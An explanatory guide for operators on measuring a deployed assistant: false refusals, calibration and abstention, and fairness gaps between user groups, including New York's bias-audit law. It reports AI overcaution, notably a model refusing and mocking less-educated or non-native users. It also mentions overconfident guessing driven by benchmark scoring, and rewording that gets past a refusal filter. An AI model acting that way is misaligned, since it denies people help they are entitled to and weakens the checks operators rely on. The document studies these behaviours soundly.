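Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with stronger filters for general use and a less restricted version for vetted organisations. An operator that builds on such a model should log filter events alongside model versions and prompts, because the provider can change the filter while the operator's software stays the same.

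### What users do after a refusal

A customer who gets no help can rephrase, give up or go elsewhere. When a filter stops a message to Fable, the default is an automatic switch to another model. Anthropic explains on its support site that users who turn this off can edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to a less capable model.

Retries distort the count of false refusals. Suppose Version A's 990 false refusals come from 600 customers, of whom 390 tried again and were refused again. If the company made the refusal so blunt that nobody retried, false refusals would drop from 990 to 600, but the same 600 customers would still go without an answer. The company should therefore also count the customers who never got an answer and check whether some groups are over-represented among them.

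A successful retry is also ambiguous, because the customer may have clarified a reasonable question or an impostor may have found wording that gets past the filter. The two fireworks requests to o3 show that the latter is possible. Staff can often tell the two cases apart by reading the messages side by side.

People who leave after a refusal are harder to study. tianpan.co describes complaints shifting from "the AI was wrong" to "the AI wouldn't try", and cites research in which users were less satisfied with refusals on ethical grounds than with technical ones such as "I don't have access to that data". The energy company can match refused conversations to phone calls from the same account over the next few days, but it will not see a customer who asks a different chatbot the gas question. Customers who learn not to ask also disappear from the following week's requests, so the false-refusal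 rate can fall even if the assistant hasn't improved.

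## Does the system's confidence match how often it is right?

An assistant may decline a question that policy allows because it has no reliable answer. How well it makes that decision depends on how accurately it can estimate its chance of being right. Calibration is how closely those estimates match how often it is right. If a calibrated assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 are right. Its operator can then use the confidence to decide which answers to send and which to pass to staff.

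### Calibration and discrimination

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, often ten, and takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

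The Brier score needs no bands. It counts each result as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose staff check 1,000 of the energy company's answers (the figures are illustrative):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
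| 60% | 500 | 300 (60%) | 0 | 0.24 |

The two bands are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.05 and the Brier score is 0.205.

Another assistant is also right 70% of the time but states 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than that of the assistant in the table. The company can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the assistant that always states 70% and 0.62 for the one in the table. It would be 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

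The Brier score reflects both properties. Compared with always stating 70%, the assistant in the table improves its score by 0.01 by separating its better answers from its worse ones, and worsens it by 0.005 through overconfidence. The company can remove the 0.005 penalty by treating every stated 90% as 80%, which is called recalibration. Discrimination is harder to improve, because this kind of recalibration doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

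Calibration error is also noisy in small samples. If staff checked 200 answers spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, more than the 0.05 in the example. With 2,000 answers, it would still have an ECE of about 0.02.

Two models can have different calibration errors only because one is right more often. If both state 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.15. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. On those questions, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two. An operator choosing a model for how well it recognizes its own errors should make this comparison. An operator that only wants to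 know how far to trust the stated confidence on its own traffic still needs the ordinary calibration error.

### Where confidence comes from

A language model does not produce one definitive confidence figure. Operators can obtain an estimate in several ways:

| Source | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the words, or parts of words, in its answer | Some providers do not supply them, and they depend on wording as well as facts |
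| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | It is often too high and changes with the prompt |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count matching answers | It costs more, and a repeated mistake looks certain |
| Hedging words | Look for phrases such as "I think" or "probably" | They are vague and may not match the other signals |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods of estimating confidence in medical consultations. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement and four use stated confidence.

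Token probabilities depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. AUROC averaged 0.57 when they measured the probabilities after a bare question and 0.76 when they measured them after the prompt that had produced the answer. The model's stated confidence scored 0.70, so token probabilities could look better or worse than stated confidence depending on the preceding text. Their main test covered five fairly small open models, but the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. An operator should therefore record token probabilities when the assistant writes its live reply rather than reconstruct them later with a different prompt.

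The confidence percentages that models state were long the weakest source of confidence estimates, and in small models they still can be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The strongest models have improved quickly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident on that task, by up to 29 percentage points. Among those tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about six points.

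Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. But on a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average and was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated 98% on average and was right 97% of the time. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a rule such as sending any answer with stated confidence above 95% would have worked better with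 GPT-5.6 Sol than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The wording of the request for a confidence figure also matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts that ask for a "probability" or a "confidence" on different scales, and finds that larger models give more stable figures. The company should keep this prompt the same over time, as it does with a judge model's instructions.

Agreement between repeated answers has a firmer theoretical basis. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, are well calibrated by this measure. Operators mostly run models that have had that training, and the result may not carry over to them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence and found a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar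 kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

Most customers see the system's confidence only through its hedging words. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model should hedge when it would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They think current models do this poorly but consider it achievable, because a model only has to report its own uncertainty, not detect every error. The company can check whether hedges are informative by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. If 30% of hedged answers and 28% of unhedged ones are wrong, customers can learn almost nothing from a hedge about whether an answer is right.

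All four sources miss errors that come from outside the model. If the tariff page is out of date, the assistant may quote the old price with a high token probability, state 99% confidence, repeat the same price ten times and never hedge.

### When the assistant should abstain

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. An operator can usually lower the error rate among those answers by lowering coverage. If the assistant in the first table answers everything, 30% of its answers are wrong. If it gives only the answers it rates at 90% confidence, its error rate falls to 20%, but coverage falls to 50% and customers miss 300 correct answers.

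The best threshold depends on costs. Suppose a right answer costs the company nothing, a wrong one costs £20 to fix, and a handover to staff costs £4. An answer with probability p of being right then costs (1 − p) × £20 on average, which is below £4 only when p is above 80%. If answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, they would cost £2 each on average. They are right only 80% of the time, so they cost £4 on average, and the company saves nothing by letting the assistant give them.

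An operator gives up less coverage when a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, an operator would have to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. More capable models can have the same limitation on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

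#### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much overconfident guessing to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

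Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and at 90% it loses nine.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tests a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answered each factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the safeguard would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But the scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer imply that wrong answers fell from about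 44% of questions to 14%.

This result bears on a disagreement about why models hallucinate (make plausible false statements). OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain on the right questions. If so, better incentives would reduce errors mostly by suppressing right answers as well. GPT-5 evidently had some ability to tell them apart that it wasn't using, since the safeguard removed about two-thirds of its errors and only a seventh of its right answers. But it was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered, so changing the incentives would probably help without solving the problem.

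#### Thresholds in the prompt

The energy company might instruct its assistant to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The four leading models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they were still overconfident. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

The stated threshold may have no effect on smaller models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. An operator that tests only one threshold could easily mistake the effect of the wording for caution, so it should test several and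 check whether abstention rises with the threshold.

Separate software can instead apply the threshold, using recalibrated confidence. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers, but it relies on the recalibration staying accurate. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the software scored worse at the 75% threshold than the "I abstain" line alone.

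Besides answering or abstaining, an agent can look something up, verify a result or ask for help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that traditional calibration measures miss these decisions. The company could count how often the payment-plan agent changed an account without checking an uncertain detail, and how often it ran a check it did not need.

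### Calibration on live traffic

To measure calibration, an operator has to find out which answers were correct, and the cases it hears about are rarely representative. Of the 500 answers that the assistant gave at 90% confidence, 100 were wrong. If customers dispute half of the wrong answers and the operator counts every undisputed answer as correct, it finds 450 correct answers out of 500, or 90%, and the overconfident assistant appears perfectly calibrated. If customers also dispute 25 correct answers and the operator looks only at disputed ones, it finds 25 correct answers out of 75, or 33%, and the assistant appears far more overconfident than it is.

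A random sample avoids both errors, provided that staff judge the answers without relying on complaints. Staff can check more of the cases they consider risky if they weight the results, as in stratified sampling. They should decide in advance how to treat refusals. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

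Abstention creates another gap in the labels. If the company passes every low-confidence question to staff, it can't see how well the assistant would have answered them, so it can't tell whether the threshold is too strict. It could have the assistant draft answers to a random sample of a few hundred of these questions. Staff would compare the drafts with their own replies and never send the drafts.

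Some labels also arrive late. Staff can check a quoted price the same day, but an error about a meter reading may not be found until the next bill. If answers that take longer to check are wrong more often, the latest weeks will always look better calibrated than they are. The company should group answers by the week the assistant gave them and compare weeks only after the same waiting period.

An overall calibration figure can hide errors that cancel each other out. Suppose the assistant states 80% confidence in all its answers about tariffs and debt, but is right 90% of the time on tariffs and 70% on debt. With equal numbers of each, its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is overconfident about debt. If debt questions rise to three-quarters of this traffic in January, accuracy falls to 75% and an overall error of five points appears, although the assistant has not changed.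 Measuring calibration separately for each topic would have revealed the problem in summer.

Conditions can also change within one type of question. In Sánchez's main test, models answered financial questions from a folder that held either only the relevant documents or many irrelevant ones as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the irrelevant documents were included. A recalibration based only on folders of relevant documents would therefore be unsafe to use when irrelevant ones are mixed in.

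A small, steady supply of new labels makes such changes easier to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring. Its method significantly shortened the average time to an alarm when traffic drifted, and worked better when the model that supplied the machine labels was more accurate. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer judge models give verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence, but a verdict and the confidence in it can both be wrong.

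### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence is available as soon as the system answers, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from it alone. The simplest method takes average confidence as the estimate. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) compares this with a method based on the change in average confidence. Suppose the assistant was right 70% of the time in summer with an average confidence of 75%, and its average confidence falls to 66% in January. The first method estimates January's accuracy at 66%. The second subtracts the nine-point fall from summer's accuracy to get 61%, which allows for the assistant's earlier overconfidence.

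*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold instead. Summer's accuracy was 70%, so the threshold is set at the confidence level that 70% of summer's answers exceed. If 62% of January's answers exceed the same threshold, January's estimated accuracy is 62%. In the paper's tests on image and text classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

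All such methods depend on the relation between confidence and correctness staying the same or changing predictably. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change, because old labels and new questions do not determine the new correct answers. Suppose the energy company raises its prices on 1 January but forgets to update the page the assistant consults. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant answers them with the same confidence, so every estimate stays the same even though most quoted prices are now wrong.

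In the more recent *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) train a small classifier to predict the quality of a chatbot's reply from its token probabilities, then average the predictions for each category of conversation. For some models, the averages correlated with a judge model's scores at up to 0.91 and identified the worst categories almost perfectly, but for others they did not. Even where the method works, its estimates repeat the judge's mistakes. The company could use a drop in estimated quality to decide which conversations staff should read first, but staff would still need to read some when the estimate is steady.

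### What users believe

Customers usually see no token probabilities or percentages, so they have to judge from the text whether a reply is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The study's 301 participants read questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

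When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token-based confidence, so the explanations left out useful information about uncertainty that was available inside the system.

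Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An energy company that lengthens its assistant's replies could therefore raise customers' trust without improving accuracy. Participants gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's confidence were kept, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

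However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the expertise to find a better answer even when they recognised a doubtful one. A customer who doubts a quoted price has a similar problem unless the reply also links to the tariff table or offers a call with staff.

The models in these experiments are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, so the participants may have been more overconfident than customers who mostly ask easy questions. The company can measure this gap for its own customers by asking a random sample of them how likely a reply is to be right, then having staff check the same replies. It can calculate ECE and AUROC from the customers' estimates as it does from the assistant's.

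## How can unequal performance between groups be detected?

Wrong replies do the most harm to customers who can't tell whether a reply is right. Some groups of customers may also get more wrong replies than others, and an average over all traffic will not show the difference. How to detect it depends on whether the system makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to, or serves the people who use it, as the energy company's assistant does. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, calls fairness towards the people being judged "third-person" and fairness towards the user "first-person".

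### Decisions about people

Researchers use several definitions of fairness for systems that decide about people. Three common ones are:

- demographic parity, where the system approves the same share of each group;
- equal error rates, where it wrongly refuses the same share of deserving people in each group, and wrongly approves the same share of undeserving ones;
- calibration within groups, where a given score is right equally often whichever group a person belongs to.

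Suppose the energy company uses a model to decide which customers may pay off a debt in instalments. The model gives each customer either an 80% or a 20% chance of keeping up the payments, and the company approves those at 80%. The base rate is the share of a group who would in fact keep up. In this illustrative example, each group has 1,000 customers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would keep up payments (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
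| Scored 80% and approved | 500 | 200 |
| Approved customers who would keep up | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Scored 20% and refused | 500 | 800 |
| Refused customers who would keep up | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Share of reliable payers refused | 20% | 50% |
| Share of unreliable payers approved | 20% | 6% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But the company approves 50% of Group A and only 20% of Group B, and it refuses half of Group B's reliable payers. To reach demographic parity, it could approve another 300 people in Group B who scored 20%, but about 240 of them would miss payments. The error rates would also still differ, because the company would refuse 31% of Group B's reliable payers and approve 41% of its unreliable ones, compared with 20% of each in Group A.

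A better model would narrow these differences, but only a perfect one could remove them. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for scores. Let x be the average score of people who would keep up payments and y the average score of people who would not. Balanced errors require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, p:

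p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). If p differs between the groups, x and y can both be equal across the groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts everyone correctly. In the example, x is 0.68 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B.

Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. If the company approved the same share of reliable payers in both groups, and the same share of unreliable ones, it would approve a larger share of the group with the higher proportion of reliable payers. The overall approval rates could match only if the company approved reliable and unreliable payers equally often, which would make the model useless.

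An operator therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most for each decision. For instalments, the worst error is probably refusing a customer who would have paid, so the operator should compare how often this happens to such customers in each group. The operator should also question the base rates, because if Group B received more wrong bills in the past, it may have missed more payments for that reason.

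Error rates are hard to measure because the company learns whether customers keep up payments only if it approves them. To estimate how many reliable payers it refuses, it would have to approve a few low-scoring customers at random. Measuring demographic parity requires only the decisions and each person's group, which makes it much easier to write into law.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

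impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In the instalment example, Group B's ratio would be 0.4. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

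If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. Two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares among the top 5% of scorers, who may be the only people invited to interview.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53%, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some audits revealed little about the tool in use. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit with little or no data about its own applicants. Where real data were scarce, auditors could use test data, and in some cases they generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

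An employer also has wide latitude to decide whether its tool falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation (*Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. These findings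 show that publishing an impact ratio achieves little if nobody checks it, but they provide little evidence about whether the ratio is a good measure.

### Gaps in how an assistant serves people

The energy company's assistant mostly answers questions, so no approval rate exists to compare. The company can instead compare how well it serves each group:

| Gap | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
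| Success | Share of requests the assistant handled correctly and completely |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate requests it declined, including evasive answers and needless handovers |
| Tone | Share of replies that readers find condescending, curt or mocking |
| Outcome | Share of customers whose problem was solved a month later |

A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, customers with limited English might get correct answers as often as everyone else but solve fewer problems, because the answers are hard for them to understand.

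Suppose 90,000 customers use the assistant in English each week and 10,000 use it in other languages. The company releases an update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English-language users | 80% (72,000 successes) | 82% (73,800) |
| Other users | 60% (6,000) | 50% (5,000) |
| All users | 78% (78,000) | 78.8% (78,800) |
| Gap | 20 points | 32 points |

The overall success rate rises by 0.8 points, even though 1,000 more people using languages other than English don't get a correct answer. English-language users outnumber the others nine to one, so if their success rate improved by two points, the overall rate would still rise with any decline of less than 18 points in the other languages.

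The company should report each group's success rate as well as the gap between them. If success in English fell from 80% to 75% and the other group's rate stayed at 60%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15 even though neither group's results had improved.

It should also check whether the groups ask for the same things. If customers who write in other languages ask about debt more often, some of the 20-point gap may come from harder requests. Adjusting both groups to the same reference mix of requests, as with summer and January traffic, would show how much of the gap this explains.

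### When the operator does not know who belongs to which group

Most operators have no record of their users' ethnicity, education or first language. The simplest remedy is to test by characteristics they do know. The energy company can see the language a customer writes in and the account's region. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested several models by language, asking the same questions in different languages ten times each. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Even the Aya models, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, did worse in Swahili.

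A judge model graded those answers, so its weakness in some languages could have produced the gap. To check, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, and found that the language of an answer did not affect its grade. An operator needs a similar check. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong in every language, and the judge flags 80% of them. If it also flags 5% of correct answers in English but 15% in Polish, it will flag 12.5% of all English answers and 21.5% of all Polish ones, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

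Language and region are also crude proxies for the characteristics of interest. A Polish speaker who writes in English counts as an English-language user, and people within any region differ in those characteristics.

#### Asking people

The company could ask a random sample of customers about their first language, age or disability, and explain why it wants to know. Participation should be voluntary, so some people will not answer. They may differ from those who do, particularly if the company sends the survey only in English.

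Missing answers can change the result completely. Of the New York audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could matter. If a people in a group are known to have applied, s of them were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, then that group's selection rate lies between two extremes:

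s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

This group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. In the example where 40 of 100 women advanced, another 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere between 27% (40/150) and 60% (90/150). With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2.

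With these bounds, which rest on a deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones. The energy company could report both kinds of range for its survey, since a narrow range would show that the missing answers hardly affect the results.

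#### Inferring group membership

An operator can also guess a person's group from a name, address or writing style. Mistaken guesses mix the groups together and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of a company's customers have limited English, and they succeed 60% of the time, compared with 80% for fluent customers. The company's software correctly identifies 80% of the customers with limited English but also mislabels 10% of the fluent ones. Just over half of the people it labels as having limited English are then fluent, and the labeled group's success rate is 71%, compared with 80% for everyone else. The measured gap is about nine points instead of 20.

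The company could correct for this if it knew the software's error rates, which it might estimate from customers who answered the survey. The correction assumes that mislabelled customers are as well served as the rest of their true group. That may be false if the software misses people with limited English because they write well enough to get good answers.

Guessing someone's ethnicity or disability also intrudes on their privacy, and some rules forbid it. New York's law on bias audits, for example, does not allow inferred data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and data reliability among the aspects of that law that need attention. They work for an auditing company that built software for these audits.

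### Paired prompts

An operator that doesn't know which groups its users belong to can still test for unequal performance by sending the system pairs of requests that differ only in a name or a way of writing, then comparing the replies. Social scientists have long used this method. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names had a 50% higher callback rate than those with distinctly Black names.

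#### Names

In its 2024 study, OpenAI took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. It used only first messages because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A language model then judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. ChatGPT's replies vary even when the name stays the same, so OpenAI subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype from those that reinforced it.

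Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or other aspects of quality between genders or races. They detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs across random English prompts, but the rate varied by task. It was above 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, to write a story. Every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. The later stages of training had made these biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

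Human raters largely agreed with the judge about gender but less so about race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain. OpenAI was also studying its own products, and outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the conversations are private.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a newer version of the test, which uses more than 600 difficult prompts and male or female names. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o-mini often showed bias. It considers these prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured rate by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That factor may be wrong for later models, whose biases may show up on different prompts.

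#### Education and fluency

Changing a name does not change how a person writes or what they ask about. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026; first released in 2024) instead tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 by putting a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin, and the questions covered science and common misconceptions.

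All three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English, and the decline was largest for users who were both. *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (MIT News) reports that Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from these users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was provided. The model sometimes refused to answer questions about anatomy or nuclear power for less-educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for others. The researchers read its refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less-educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

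These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how current systems perform. Customers rarely state their level of education, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may obtain this information from them. An operator could repeat the experiment cheaply after each release.

Later work has examined the language people use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) concerns worse service to speakers of particular dialects. In *Lost in Translation*, a study of fluency, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of proficiency, with proficiency scored separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then collected replies to 5,000 of these prompts from each of 34 open models.

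Prompts with poorer organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, but the models did not copy spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt, on a four-point scale, was associated with replies that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential aspect would therefore correspond to about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

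Part of this effect may come from weak content in the prompts rather than unequal treatment. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient, and anyone would struggle to answer such a prompt well. A separate comparison used prompts that were similar in meaning. Better vocabulary and mechanics still helped there, but better grammar went with slightly worse replies. A model wrote all the prompts, the originals were all in Chinese, and every task involved writing. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with human ratings. The study is good evidence that fluency can affect reply quality, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be for people asking about energy bills.

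The energy company could take 300 real questions with known answers and have people who are learning English rewrite each one in their own words. If the assistant quotes the right price to the fluent writer but the wrong one to the learner, the wording caused the error.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The company should sample each group separately, as it does with easy and hard requests. With 200 conversations from each group, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about nine points, compared with about 16 in a plain random sample of 400.

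Detecting a change in the gap is harder, because both measurements of the gap are uncertain. If staff read 200 conversations from each group before the update and 200 after it, the increase from 20 to 32 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, as large as the increase. Reading 800 from each group both times would halve the margin.

Some groups will never supply 800 conversations. If 50 customers a week write in Welsh, staff can read all their conversations, combine several months of data and add paired prompts. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and many audits therefore have no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants. Publishing an uncertain estimate with its margin of error would be more informative than leaving the group out.

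A fixed impact ratio threshold such as 0.8 is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and 20 people from each of two groups apply. The impact ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time by chance.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. If an operator serves 20 groups equally well and tests each for a gap at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap, assuming the tests are independent. The same effect helps reconcile two findings from New York. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios in their early sample exceeded 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, 56% of audits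 with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

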